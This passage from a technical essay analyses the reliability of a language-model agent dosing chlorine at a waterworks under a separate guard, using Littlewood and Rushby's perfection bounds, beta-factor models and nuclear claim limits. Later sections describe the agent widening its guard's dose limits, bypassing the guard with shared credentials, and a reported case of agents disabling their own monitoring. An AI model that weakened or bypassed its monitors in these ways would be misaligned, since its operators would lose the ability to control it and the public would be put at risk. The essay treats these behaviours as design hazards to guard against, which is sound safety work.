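1. Sort the possibilities by whether A fails and whether B is perfect. If A succeeds, the pair succeeds. If A fails but B is perfect, the pair still succeeds. The pair can therefore fail only when A fails and B is imperfect.
2. An imperfect B might still handle the demand correctly. The proof pessimistically assumes that it never does, so that an imperfect B fails every time A fails. The probability that the pair fails is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
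3. The events "A fails" and "B is imperfect" are independent once *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are known. Whether B has a fault was settled when somebody built it, and that gives no information about whether the next demand is one that A mishandles. The probability of both is therefore *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>.

The pessimism in step 2 makes the independence in step 3 believable. Hard demands can link B's failures to A's, but they can't affect whether B is imperfect, which is the same for every demand. In the example with the hard demands, B certainly has a fault, so *p*<sub>B</sub> is 1 and the theorem gives one failure in 1,000. That is ten times too high, but it errs on the safe side, whereas the simple product of failure rates is too low.

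### What the assessor does not know

Nobody knows *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked even though the events are independent. Suppose the assessor thinks the protective task is equally likely to be easy or hard to get right. If it is easy, *p*<sub>A</sub> is 0.0001 and *p*<sub>B</sub> is 0.001. If it is hard, they are 0.0019 and 0.019. The averages are 0.001 and 0.01, and their product is 10<sup>-5</sup>. But the assessor's expected value of *p*<sub>A</sub>*p*<sub>B</sub> is the average of the two products, about 1.8 × 10<sup>-5</sup>.

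Littlewood and Rushby argue that only concerns common to both channels should link the beliefs, such as a misunderstood requirement or a shared mechanism. They collect these in a single term *C*, the assessor's probability that something makes A certain to fail and B certain to be imperfect. With *P*<sub>A</sub> and *P*<sub>B</sub> for the assessor's average values,

probability that the pair fails on a demand ≤ *C* + *P*<sub>A</sub> × *P*<sub>B</sub>.

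Their example uses 10<sup>-5</sup> for *C*, 10<sup>-3</sup> for *P*<sub>A</sub> and 10<sup>-2</sup> for *P*<sub>B</sub>, which gives 2 × 10<sup>-5</sup>. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a chapter for assessors who work with IEC 61508, repeats the calculation with a *P*<sub>B</sub> of 10<sup>-3</sup> and gets 1.1 × 10<sup>-5</sup>. The tenfold improvement in channel B lowers the risk by less than half, because *C* is unchanged and now accounts for nearly all of it.

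Littlewood's original argument for Sizewell B reaches one failure in ten million by multiplying the primary system's 10<sup>-3</sup> by the secondary's 10<sup>-4</sup> probability of imperfection. With the same floor, a *C* of 10<sup>-5</sup>, the total would be about a hundred times too high. The theorem therefore solves the problem of hard demands but not that of shared causes, whose contribution must be estimated separately.

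### The version for a guarded agent

A reactor's protection systems wait for a demand, whereas the waterworks agent acts every few minutes and the guard watches it. Littlewood and Rushby cover this arrangement too, calling the working component the operational channel and the guard the monitor. If *F* is the rate at which the operational channel breaks the safety rule, *P* is the monitor's probability of imperfection, and *M* is the rate of failures from mechanisms the two share, then

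rate of undetected failures ≤ *M* + *F* × *P*.

The proof is the same, applied to a short interval of time instead of a single demand.

At the waterworks, *F* is 100 bad doses a year. If the works can justify a *P* of 10<sup>-3</sup>, the expected number of harmful doses that break the rule and get through is at most 0.1 a year plus *M*. This bound covers only the *a*·*g* part of the risk, so permitted doses that do harm and commands that bypass the guard add further risk.

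That result, an average of 0.1 harmful doses a year, is a thousand times the target, but the chance of any such dose in a year is only about one in 1,000, plus the chance of a shared failure. The two figures differ because the harm is concentrated in the unlikely case that the guard has a fault. If 1,000 waterworks each had a guard written by a different team, on average 999 of the guards would be perfect. The remaining one, on the pessimistic assumption, would let through all 100 bad doses a year. That averages 0.1 harmful doses a year per waterworks, but only one waterworks in 1,000 would have any.

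Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, give the general formula. If a faulty guard misses a share *q* of demands, then

probability of no miss in *n* demands = (1 − *P*) + *P*(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The term 1 − *P*, the probability that the guard has no faults, does not depend on *n*, so the chance of getting through without a miss never falls below it, however long the system runs. With an ordinary failure rate, that chance falls toward zero as *n* grows, as the table shows. The table leaves out shared causes.

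| Guard | Expected harmful doses in the first year | Chance of any in the first year | Chance of any in 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to miss one demand in 1,000 on average | 0.1 | 0.095 | practically 1 |
| Perfect with probability 0.999, otherwise misses everything | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| The same, with the agent halted after the first harmful dose | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The top two rows have the same expected number but very different chances of harm. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, warn assessors that the average failure probability alone is not enough to work out the chance of surviving many demands.

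The bottom row shows a simple improvement, which is to halt the agent for good after the first harmful dose. A faulty guard can then let through one harmful dose instead of 100 a year, so the expected number falls from 0.1 to about 0.001. Something other than the guard, presumably the chlorine analyser, has to detect the harm, and a conventional controller has to take over the dosing. Detecting the harm a week late would raise the expected number only to about 0.003, because the model proposes a bad dose about every four days and about two more would get through.

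Even if staff notice the harm at once, the limit of 0.001 expected harmful doses is ten times the target for the first year. But that limit covers the guard's whole life, so over ten years it averages 10<sup>-4</sup> a year, which meets the target. The average holds only if nobody changes the guard, because each revision brings a new chance of a fault. If the works revised its dose limits every year, with a one-in-1,000 chance of a fault each time, it could expect up to 0.001 harmful doses a year.

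Halting also removes a weakness in the argument. The events in step 3 are independent only if the guard does not influence the model, which is not the case when the guard sends its refusals back to a language model. If a harmful dose disturbed the water and the model then made more mistakes, a works with a faulty guard might have more than the 100 bad doses a year that engineers counted with a working one. Bounding the chance of any harm at all avoids this problem, because a perfect guard lets no bad dose through. Harm of this kind therefore requires an imperfect guard, whatever the model does.

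### The price of refusing

Adding a guard creates a risk that the model alone did not pose, because the guard can refuse a safe command. Littlewood and Rushby give a matching formula. If *P*<sub>2</sub> is the probability that the guard has a fault that could make it refuse wrongly, *F*<sub>2</sub> is how often such a faulty guard would do so, and *M*<sub>2</sub> covers shared mechanisms such as a broken sensor, then

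rate of spurious blocks ≤ *M*<sub>2</sub> + *F*<sub>2</sub> × *P*<sub>2</sub>.

The model's reliability does not appear in this formula because a faulty guard can refuse a good command without any error by the model, whereas a missed overdose requires both a bad command and a faulty guard. The guard checks 99,900 good commands a year, so a faulty guard that wrongly refused one in 1,000 of them would cause about 100 spurious blocks a year. With a *P*<sub>2</sub> of 10<sup>-3</sup>, the expected number of spurious blocks is 0.1 a year.

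Whether 0.1 is acceptable depends on how much harm a spurious block does. Littlewood and Rushby multiply each rate by the harm from its worst consequence and add the results. A false alarm about an airliner's fuel does little harm, since the pilots just work through a checklist. Blanking the instruments of a stalled aircraft, as happened on Flight 903, is much more dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that *P*<sub>2</sub> may have to be as low as 10<sup>-6</sup> if the consequences are serious, but that tests showing a low *F*<sub>2</sub> could relax this to about 10<sup>-3</sup>. The waterworks can easily run such tests by replaying a year of permitted commands and checking that the guard passes them all.

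The formula leaves out correct refusals. A monitor turns a wrong action into no action. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that this can still be dangerous, so a larger system has to make up for the lost function. In an aircraft, such refusals should be rare. The waterworks guard would correctly refuse 100 doses a year, each time leaving the pump at its last setting. If one refusal in 10,000 left the water unsafe, the works could expect 0.01 harmful events a year, a hundred times the target, even if the guard had no faults. The backup that sets a dose after a refusal therefore deserves about as much scrutiny as the guard.

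### Multiply the claims and add the doubts

*C* is hard to estimate, but Littlewood and Povyakalo found a way to do without it. The assessor states a bound for each channel separately, with a level of confidence, and does not have to say how the two beliefs are linked. The bound for the pair is the product of the separate bounds, and the doubt about it is at most the sum of the separate doubts. An assessor who is 95 per cent confident that *p*<sub>A</sub> is below 10<sup>-4</sup>, and 90 per cent confident that *p*<sub>B</sub> is below 10<sup>-4</sup>, can be at least 85 per cent confident that the pair fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million.

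The product can exceed 10<sup>-8</sup> only if at least one of the two bounds is wrong. The chance of that is at most 5 + 10 = 15 per cent, however strongly the beliefs are connected.

The rule also works for rates. If engineers at the waterworks are 95 per cent confident that the model proposes no more than 120 bad doses a year, and 95 per cent confident that *P* is at most 10<sup>-3</sup>, they can be 90 per cent confident that *F* × *P* is at most 0.12 a year. But doubts add up, so ten claims held with 95 per cent confidence each could leave only 50 per cent confidence in the whole argument.

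More seriously, a confidence bound does not limit the expected probability of failure. Littlewood and Povyakalo take an assessor who is 95 per cent sure that *p*<sub>A</sub> is below 10<sup>-5</sup> and 95 per cent sure that *p*<sub>B</sub> is below 10<sup>-2</sup>. The rule gives 90 per cent confidence in a bound of 10<sup>-7</sup>. But both beliefs could be wrong in the same 5 per cent of cases, with A certain to fail and B certain to be imperfect. The expected probability of failure could then be as high as 0.05, half a million times the bound.

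Ruling out the worst values greatly reduces the expected probability. If the same assessor is certain that *p*<sub>A</sub> is no higher than 10<sup>-3</sup> and *p*<sub>B</sub> no higher than 0.1, the formula gives about 5 × 10<sup>-6</sup>. Such certainty is hard to reach, and a misunderstood requirement could undermine it. The rule seems useful for comparing designs, but the waterworks target concerns an expected number of harmful doses, which still requires an estimate of the shared causes.

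### What formal verification contributes

All these results need a value for *P*. A natural way to support a small value is formal verification, which uses a computer to prove that a program meets a precise specification. The proof does not show that the specification itself is right, so it would not catch a limit mistyped in the specification as 40 instead of 4.0.

Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, accepts this and asks how much each possible weakness should add to *P*. He leaves out misunderstood safety requirements, the most common cause of failure in critical systems, because they undermine the whole safety case. He includes slips in writing down a requirement that people had understood correctly, such as 40 instead of 4.0, and considers them the dominant concern in verification. He ranks gaps between what the proof describes and what the computer runs second,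 and errors in the proof-checking software last.

| Weakness | Rushby's suggested share of *P* | At the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| The formal specification is wrong | about 10<sup>-4</sup> | Someone mistypes a limit |
| The proof leaves something out | about 10<sup>-4</sup> | The proof covers the comparison but not the code that reads the number |
| The proof checker accepts a false proof | 10<sup>-5</sup> or less | A bug in the checker hides a fault in the guard |

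The shares add up to about 2 × 10<sup>-4</sup>. Littlewood and Rushby consider anything from 10<sup>-2</sup> to 10<sup>-4</sup> credible, so the waterworks value of 10<sup>-3</sup> is in the middle of their range.

Even a guard that only compares a dose with two limits can have a fault that a proof misses. Suppose the guard blocks a dose if it is above the maximum or below the minimum. A proof that treats doses as ordinary numbers will confirm that nothing outside the limits gets through. But computers also have a special value called "not a number", which results from operations such as dividing zero by zero. Under the usual rules, checking whether this value is above, below or equal to a limit always gives false, so the guard passes it to the pump. The fault is removed if the guard instead passes a dose only when it is at least the minimum and at most the maximum.

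Rushby recommends challenging a specification by trying to prove claims that should follow from it and checking that claims that should fail do fail. Asking whether the guard blocks every value that is not a valid dose would probably have exposed this fault. He also recommends thoroughly testing the finished program on the computer that will run it, because a proof about the design cannot rule out errors in what surrounds it.

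Experience with larger programs supports his ranking. Researchers found 16 bugs in three formally verified distributed systems, in which several computers work together. They trace the bugs to violated assumptions, according to the summary quoted by Jones (2017) in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. A reply by Faria (2017), under the same title, quotes another passage in which they report that the bugs were in the specification, the connecting code and the supporting tools, and that more than eight months of searching found none in the verified protocols.

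kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a similar result from 2026. The author bombarded a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, with test inputs. In 105 million runs, the verified code produced no memory errors. But there was a buffer overflow, a fault that lets a program write outside its allotted memory, in the unverified software on which programs written in the proof language Lean run.

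Rushby's low figure for the proof checker now looks less reliable. In 2009 he knew of no case in which a major verification tool had produced a false result that was then used elsewhere. In July 2026, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announced a fix for a bug in the kernel, the core that checks Lean's proofs. A malicious program could use the bug to get any theorem accepted. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Days later, somebody published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and the security site Openwall (2026) reports that both Lean's kernel and an independent checker accepted it. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reported another bug, which let a bogus proof appear as checked in all stable versions up to 4.33.1.

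Triggering the Lean bug repaired in July requires deliberate trickery, so an engineer who writes an honest proof about two limits is unlikely to do it by accident. The bug matters more if the works asks an AI system to write both the guard and its proof and rewards it for getting the proof accepted. In that case 10<sup>-5</sup> seems too low for the chance that the checker is wrong, unless someone also reads the proof or checks it in a separate, protected process. For a guard this small, people can read all of it.

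### Whether anyone can estimate perfection

Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody has experience in assessing probabilities of imperfection, and that they chose a cautious value for their example. No plant keeps statistics on how many of its programs are perfect, and a record without failures doesn't show that a program is perfect.

Rushby and colleagues suggest two ways to collect evidence. Researchers could ask certifiers to imagine 100 programs that had passed a given set of checks and estimate how many might ever fail because of a particular kind of flaw. Or they could count how many approved programs have been in service for years without such a failure. Rushby and colleagues think aircraft certifiers already judge, without saying so, how likely software is to have no faults. The aviation standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for its strictest level and 69 for the next. The two extra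 objectives seem unlikely to make failures a hundred times rarer, but they could plausibly make the software somewhat more likely to have no faults.

The little data that exists is discouraging. Zhao and colleagues use an old experiment in which 27 versions of the same program were tested extensively and only six never failed. That suggests a probability of imperfection of about 78 per cent, far above one in 1,000. The experimental versions presumably had much less scrutiny than a nuclear protection system gets, and they did a harder job than comparing a dose with two limits. Even so, simplicity and proof have to account for much of the gap between the two figures.

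A reviewer asked Zhao and colleagues whether assessors who feared legal consequences would be any more willing to state a few probabilities than a complete distribution. They replied that stating a few probabilities is much easier, and that an assessor who cannot do even that should refuse to make the claim. A regulator would then have no claim to approve.

The waterworks does not need a precise estimate of *P*, because it can test the guard. The assumption that a faulty guard misses every bad dose is much too pessimistic once the guard has passed many tests. Suppose it has correctly blocked *n* bad doses, drawn at random from those the model proposes. The worst case is then a faulty guard that misses about one bad dose in *n*, because one that missed many more would probably have failed the test, and one that missed far fewer would do little harm. For a small *P*, the worst-case expected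 share of bad doses missed is about *P*/(2.7 × *n*).

| Probability of imperfection before testing | Clean tests needed for an expected miss rate of one in a million |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 370 |
| 0.01 | about 3,700 |
| 0.1 | about 39,000 |

An expected miss rate of one in a million gives 10<sup>-4</sup> harmful doses a year, which equals the target before adding *M*. Without any credit for possible perfection, the rule of three required three million clean tests, though that figure is for 95 per cent confidence rather than an expected rate. The model proposes one bad dose in 1,000 commands, so collecting 370 bad doses takes about 370,000 simulated commands, or $3,700 at one cent each. Collecting 39,000 would cost about $390,000, which a large water company could afford, so even an assessor who gave the guard a one-in-ten chance of having a fault could support the claim.

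These figures depend on the same conditions as any other clean record. For example, if the tests never include a decimal comma, the guard could pass 39,000 of them and still fail in the next storm. A *P* supported by proof does not have this weakness, so testing is better used to complement proof than to replace it.

### When the guard is only nearly perfect

Testing makes a guard's faults less harmful, but it does surprisingly little to show that the guard has none. A program that fails once in a trillion demands will pass ten million tests almost as surely as a perfect one. Zhao and colleagues therefore introduced quasi-perfection, which means failing on no more than a very small share *ε* of demands. If *p*<sub>B</sub> now stands for the probability that channel B is not even quasi-perfect, the theorem for two channels becomes

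probability that the pair fails on a demand ≤ *ε*(1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>) + *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>.

The proof follows the same steps. If B is quasi-perfect, it fails on at most a share *ε* of demands. The bound does not multiply *ε* by *p*<sub>A</sub>, because A might fail on exactly those demands. If B is worse than quasi-perfect, the proof again assumes that it fails whenever A does. Setting *ε* to zero gives the original theorem.

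In one of their examples, the assessor initially believes that at least 90 per cent of comparable programs are perfect, and *ε* is one in a million. The table gives the bounds on the chance that a program that has passed the tests falls short of each standard.

| Tests passed | Not perfect | Not quasi-perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| 100,000 | 0.028 | 0.025 |
| 10 million | 0.028 | 0.0000013 |

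The bound for perfection hardly changes beyond 100,000 tests, because the worst case is a program whose faults are too rare for the tests to find. But the bound for quasi-perfection falls sharply once the number of tests is well above 1/*ε*.

To choose *ε*, Zhao and colleagues consider how many demands the system will face in its lifetime. A reactor might face 100 demands in 50 years, so an *ε* of 10<sup>-4</sup> gives a 99 per cent chance of no failure. The waterworks guard faces 5,000 in that time and would need an *ε* of 2 × 10<sup>-6</sup> for the same assurance. Even that is too high for the target, because 100 demands a year at 2 × 10<sup>-6</sup> come to 2 × 10<sup>-4</sup> harmful doses a year. An *ε* of 10<sup>-7</sup> would add only 10<sup>-5</sup> a year.

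A quasi-perfect guard also gives a guarantee that weakens over time. In 10,000 years the guard would face a million demands, and with an *ε* of 10<sup>-7</sup> it would have about a 10 per cent chance of missing at least one, compared with zero for a perfect guard. More important in practice, *ε* describes the demands the guard met in testing. A new version of the model may produce different mistakes, and an attacker may look for inputs that the guard mishandles. A perfect guard would handle these inputs too, but a quasi-perfect guard has to be tested again after a model update.

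## Causes that defeat the model and the guard together

Even a perfect guard gives no protection if the event that leads the model to choose a bad dose also gives the guard a false reading or shuts it down. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) defines a common-cause failure as the failure of two or more systems or components from one event or cause. The term *M* in the bound for a guarded agent accounts for such failures, but the waterworks calculations have so far not assigned it a value.

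### The beta-factor model

Engineers who duplicate hardware often allow for shared causes with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fixed fraction *β* of each channel's failures comes from causes that strike all the channels at once, and that the remaining failures are independent. If each of two channels fails on a demand with probability *Q*, then

probability that both fail ≈ *βQ* + [(1 − *β*)*Q*]<sup>2</sup>.

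Suppose the works runs two copies of the guard on separate computers, and either copy can block a dose. Each computer fails on one demand in 1,000, and *β* is 5 per cent. Shared causes then make both fail on 5 × 10<sup>-5</sup> of demands, and independent failures add only 9 × 10<sup>-7</sup>. The total is about fifty times the 10<sup>-6</sup> obtained by multiplying the two failure probabilities.

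| *β* | Chance that both copies are out of order | Harmful doses a year at 100 demands |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0 × 10<sup>-6</sup> | 0.0001 |
| 0.5% | 6.0 × 10<sup>-6</sup> | 0.0006 |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 0.0011 |
| 5% | 5.1 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 0.0051 |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10<sup>-4</sup> | 0.010 |

Only the first row meets the target. With *β* at 5 per cent, adding a third copy would lower the total by less than 2 per cent, because the shared causes would disable that copy too. To meet the target with two copies, each computer would have to be about fifty times more reliable.

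Engineers take values of *β* from checklists and maintenance records. The checklist in Part 6 of IEC 61508 covers points such as whether the channels' cables run separately and whether technicians service the channels at different times. The score gives a *β* of 0.5 to 5 per cent for electronics and 1 to 10 per cent for sensors and valves. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) derives values from operating experience in the Norwegian petroleum industry. The project reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas facilities and found higher values than many earlier sources give.

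Maintenance records mostly describe equipment that wore out, or that someone damaged or adjusted wrongly. Design faults follow a different pattern. Two copies of one guard program contain the same faults and miss the same doses, so for those faults *β* is 100 per cent, however far apart the computers are. If two teams write different programs, the overlap depends on which inputs each program mishandles, and a new program has no maintenance records from which to estimate it.

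The formula also assumes that shared failures fall in proportion to the others, so if better computers halve *Q*, they also halve *βQ*. That is reasonable when the shared cause is heat or damp, which sturdier parts withstand, but a more reliable computer does not make a wrong dose limit less likely.

Applying *β* to the model and the guard as a pair is harder still, because the formula is meant for channels that fail about equally often. The model errs on one command in 1,000, and the guard is supposed to miss one demand in a million. If shared causes accounted for 5 per cent of the model's errors, five harmful doses a year would get through. If engineers applied the 5 per cent to the guard's failure probability instead, harmful doses would get through on 5 × 10<sup>-8</sup> of commands, or 0.005 times a year. The two estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, and the formula provides no basis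 for choosing between them.

### One term for every shared doubt

The term *C* in Littlewood and Rushby's theorem avoids this problem because it is the assessor's probability that a shared fault exists, not a fraction of anybody's failure rate. The full bound is

*C* + (1 − *C*) × *P*<sub>A</sub> × *P*<sub>B</sub>,

where *P*<sub>A</sub> and *P*<sub>B</sub> now apply only if there is no shared fault. When *C* is small, leaving out the factor 1 − *C* makes almost no difference, which gives the shorter formula used earlier.

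Assessors have to judge how small *C* can be. Littlewood and Rushby think an assessor could plausibly defend 10<sup>-7</sup> for two channels that share hardly any machinery and no requirements beyond the basic safety requirement. They still recommend 10<sup>-5</sup>, because *C* also has to cover any remaining link between the assessor's beliefs about the two channels. They borrow the idea from British claim limits, which are the lowest probabilities of failure that assessors will accept in a claim. According to their paper, British assessors commonly set the limit for any system at around 10<sup>-4</sup> or 10<sup>-5</sup>.

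ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) advises against claiming that common causes defeat a system less than once in 100,000 demands. The regulator judges this to be the best figure that current data and methods can support for a simple system, and suggests that one in 10,000 or even one in 1,000 may be more suitable for a complex or novel one. The chlorine guard is simple, but a waterworks run by a language model is novel, so one in 100,000 seems optimistic.

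These limits set a minimum for the overall claimed probability of harm, as *C* did in the Sizewell B example. The table shows the same effect at the waterworks, assuming the guard has no faults.

| Smallest accepted chance of a shared failure, per demand | Harmful doses a year | Multiple of the target |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>-3</sup> | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 10<sup>-4</sup> | 0.01 | 100 |
| 10<sup>-5</sup> | 0.001 | 10 |

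Further proof or testing of the guard would not change these figures. If the works improved the model enough to cut demands on the guard from 100 a year to 10, the works would just meet the target in the bottom row. Otherwise it needs another layer. Where common causes rule out the required reliability, ONR calls for at least two independent safety measures. The chlorine analyser could be the second, provided that nothing links it to the guard.

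Halting the agent after the first harmful dose may also help, depending on what kind of shared cause the limit covers. *C* is the probability that a shared fault exists. If *C* is 10<sup>-5</sup>, the works has at most one chance in 100,000 of ever suffering harm from such a fault, and halting would keep the expected number of harmful doses over the system's life to that same figure. But ONR's limit is a rate per demand and must also cover passing events such as power surges. The risk of such events recurs every year, so even with halting, the expected number of harmful doses would stay near 0.001 a year.

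Littlewood and Rushby think the floor may show that people should distrust very strong claims that rely on common causes being extremely rare. It may instead show that their own method is too crude, because *C* mixes real shared faults with mere links between beliefs. They are more hopeful about a monitor that watches a working system. They expect engineers to take the monitor's rule from the safety case and to build the working system from detailed operating requirements. Because the two have such different origins, they argue, *C* can be left out. That leaves only *M*, the rate of failures from shared mechanisms such as sensors, which good design can make small.

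That argument is only partly convincing for the waterworks. The dose limits in the guard's rule are likely to appear in the model's prompt too, so the rule and the prompt share a source. *M* therefore has to cover mistaken requirements as well as shared sensors.

### Shared causes at the waterworks

A guarded agent has several shared causes of failure that a pair of relays does not. The probabilities below are invented, but they show how easily *M* can exceed the target of 10<sup>-4</sup> harmful doses a year.

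A faulty sensor can mislead both the agent and the guard. Suppose the agent sets the pump in grams of chlorine an hour, and the guard divides this by the flow of water to get the dose. The flow meter sticks at 1,000 cubic metres an hour while the real flow drops to 400. The agent wants a dose of 2.0 milligrams per litre, so it requests 2,000 grams an hour. The guard also calculates 2.0 and passes the command, but the actual dose is 5.0. If the meter sticks for a day once in 20 years, it affects 274 commands, an average of about 14 harmful doses a year.

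If comparing readings from a second flow meter caught all but one in 1,000 of these faults, the average would fall to 0.014 a year, still 140 times the target. The comparison also has to use the raw readings, because if the same program smoothed both signals, one error in it could affect both. Littlewood and Rushby warn that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse design, and mention a 2008 accident to an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, caused by a poor algorithm for removing spikes from sensor data.

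The guard's rule and the model's prompt may both be written from the same mistaken requirement. Suppose the design document gives the maximum dose as 6.0 milligrams per litre instead of 4.0. If only the guard had the wrong limit, the model would still aim below 4.0, and at most its usual 100 bad doses a year would get through. But if the prompt also gives 6.0 as an acceptable dose, the agent may choose 5.0 whenever the water turns cloudy. Ten stormy days would then produce about 2,700 overdoses, all allowed by the written rule. If the chance of such a mistake is 1 in 1,000, the expected number of overdoses is 2.7 a year, compared with 0.1 if the mistake is in the guard alone.

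Tests based on the same document would miss this mistake too, so it would be better for one engineer to derive the guard's limits from the regulations while another writes the prompt from the operating manual. A disagreement between the limits and the prompt would then expose the mistake, unless the manual and the regulations were both wrong or one engineer had copied from the other.

**Guard code written by the same model.** Suppose 20 of the model's 100 bad doses a year come from one misunderstanding about the units on the pump's scale. If a human programmer writes the guard, the chance that it contains the same misunderstanding might be 1 in 1,000, which gives an expected 0.02 harmful doses a year. If the language model writes it, the chance might be 1 in 10, which gives an expected 2. Tests written by the same model would add little, since they would probably use the wrong units too.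 A different model might also share the misunderstanding. For a guard of a few lines, the simplest remedy is to have a person who knows the pump write or read the code.

**Shared hosting or credentials.** If the agent and the guard run on one computer, a burst of activity by the agent can use up the memory and stop the guard. If commands go straight to the pump whenever the guard is down, two one-hour stoppages a year would let through about 23 unchecked commands, or an expected 0.02 harmful doses. If the pump accepts nothing without the guard's approval, no harmful dose gets through, but the pump keeps its last setting for an hour. ONR describes the ideal as equipment with no unsafe way to fail, which a waterworks can't fully achieve.

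Shared credentials can let the agent bypass the guard. The guard needs a password to send commands to the pump. If the agent runs under the same account, it has that password too and can send commands without any check. Separately, an attacker who takes over the account controls both programs.

**The agent can change its guard.** The agent's account may be able to edit the file that contains the dose limits. Suppose the agent responds to one refusal in 10,000 by widening the limits, perhaps because it was instructed to clear errors that interrupt its work. With 100 refusals a year, this happens about once a century. If nobody notices for a week, the refused dose gets through, along with about two more that the guard would have refused. That averages 0.03 harmful doses a year, or 300 times the target.

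Permission to edit the guard also undermines the theorem. The proof assumes that whether the guard is perfect was settled when it was built, so the model's errors can't affect it. But an agent with this permission can make a perfect guard imperfect, and it is most likely to do so just after proposing a bad dose. The product *F* × *P* is then no longer a bound.

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents running on its models had weakened the company's safety monitoring during their work, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). An agent's account should therefore have no permission to alter, stop or bypass its guard or the limits, alarms and logs that the guard depends on. An instruction in the prompt to leave the guard alone is not a substitute, because it relies on the agent that the guard is there to check.

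Nuclear engineers apply a similar rule to people. A draft revision of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* allows changes to a safety system's configuration, logic or data only through specially engineered and secured maintenance facilities under strict administrative control. Under the draft, operators should also control any decision to take a safety function out of service. At the waterworks, a person could change the limits from a separate computer with a second person's approval, and the agent would have no login on that computer.

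### A warning silenced by the system it watched

A failing system can disable its backup, even without permission to edit anything, if the backup was designed to depend on it. On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in one engine after about eleven hours, and a second engine began to fail a few minutes later. The aircraft had enough fuel to reach London, but the tanks feeding those two engines had run dry. The pilots opened valves that let the engines share fuel, which saved the second engine, and landed safely in Amsterdam.

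*Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (Barnett, 2007), the official British investigation, found that fuel had stopped moving between the tanks almost eight hours before the first engine failed. Two computers were supposed to control the transfers. The one in better condition acted as master, and the other was supposed to take over if the master failed. The master had most likely lost its connections to both the fuel valves and the warning system, so it could neither move fuel nor report the problem. The second computer did not take over, probably because it rated its own condition as even worse.

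The aircraft also had a separate backup unit that could signal a low fuel level. But the designers had programmed the warning computer to ignore this signal unless both control computers had failed. One of them was still sending data, so the warning computer ignored a real warning. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, because the control computers had more sensor data and could judge the fuel level better.

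The crew were not a reliable backup either. They looked at the fuel display six times without noticing the fault, because the total was correct and nobody required them to check how the fuel was distributed. Crews could also expect a fault message from the control computers on about half their flights, and maintenance staff largely ignored it if a reset worked.

Barnett recommended that the backup signal always trigger a warning, whatever the state of the other fuel systems. Airbus added direct wiring from the backup units to the warning computers and changed the warning logic. European rules at the time required an independent low-fuel warning on small aeroplanes and helicopters, but not on large airliners.

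A waterworks could easily repeat the mistake. Suppose the analyser raises too many false alarms about chlorine, so someone sets the works to ignore it whenever the guard reports itself healthy. The part of the guard that checks doses then stalls, but the part that sends the health report keeps running. In the layered design described earlier, the analyser reduced overdoses from 0.005 a year to 0.00005. If the works ignored the analyser in this way during every guard failure, the figure would stay at 0.005.

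### Looking for shared causes

Littlewood and Rushby list common-cause analysis, common-mode analysis and zonal safety analysis as established engineering methods for finding such causes. In zonal analysis, engineers take one part of an aircraft at a time and ask what a single event there, such as a burst pipe, could damage. For a guarded agent, tracing dependencies is more useful. Engineers list everything the agent relies on and everything the guard relies on, including readings, documents, programmers, computers, power supplies and passwords. Then they look for anything on both lists.

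The lists need to trace dependencies back several steps. Two flow meters from different manufacturers may seem independent even though the same technician calibrates both against the same reference. Likewise, two documents may give the same dose limit because both took it from one table in an old report.

Lists of parts can still miss failures in which every part does what its designers intended. The A340's warning computer, for example, followed its programmed logic when it ignored the backup. Bloomfield and Rushby call these system failures and attribute many of them to drawing the system's boundary too narrowly, which leaves the people and organisations around the machine out of the analysis. At the waterworks, the analysis should include the operator who gets 100 refusal notices a year and may fall into the habit of overriding them.

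Engineers can also test for shared causes directly. They can freeze the flow reading and see whether anything raises an alarm, or switch off the guard's computer and check whether a command still reaches the pump. They can log in with the agent's password and try to change a limit. A successful attempt proves that the link exists, but a failed one rules out only the route they tried.

Evidence of separation is therefore more useful against a known cause than against unknown ones. Moving the guard to its own computer, with a password the agent does not have, deals with most of the hosting and permission problems at little cost. A second flow meter that works on a different physical principle makes the sensor problem much less likely. ONR includes different working principles, design teams and manufacturers among its examples of diversity. Separate hardware does not protect against a mistaken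 requirement, so that cause probably deserves the most effort.

The checklist in IEC 61508 suggests how much credit to give for separation in general. The best answers reduce *β* to a tenth of its value for the worst answers, but not to zero, and they still leave the two copies of the guard at six times the target. An assessor can reasonably reduce *M* for each cause that the engineers have found and removed, but this doesn't justify going below the claim limit, which allows for causes that nobody has thought of. ONR would consider a better figure in exceptional circumstances if enough good data had accumulated, but a waterworks in its first years with a language-model agent would have very little.

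## Using different components to catch each other's errors

Two components can fail together even if they have separate computers, passwords and flow meters, because they face the same demands and some demands are hard for any component. This limits what engineers can gain from diverse redundancy, the use of differently built components for the same protective task. For example, the waterworks might have a second language model from another company review every dose the first one proposes. Even if the two models share no hardware, a storm can make the right dose difficult for both to work out.

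### Why independent teams produce dependent failures

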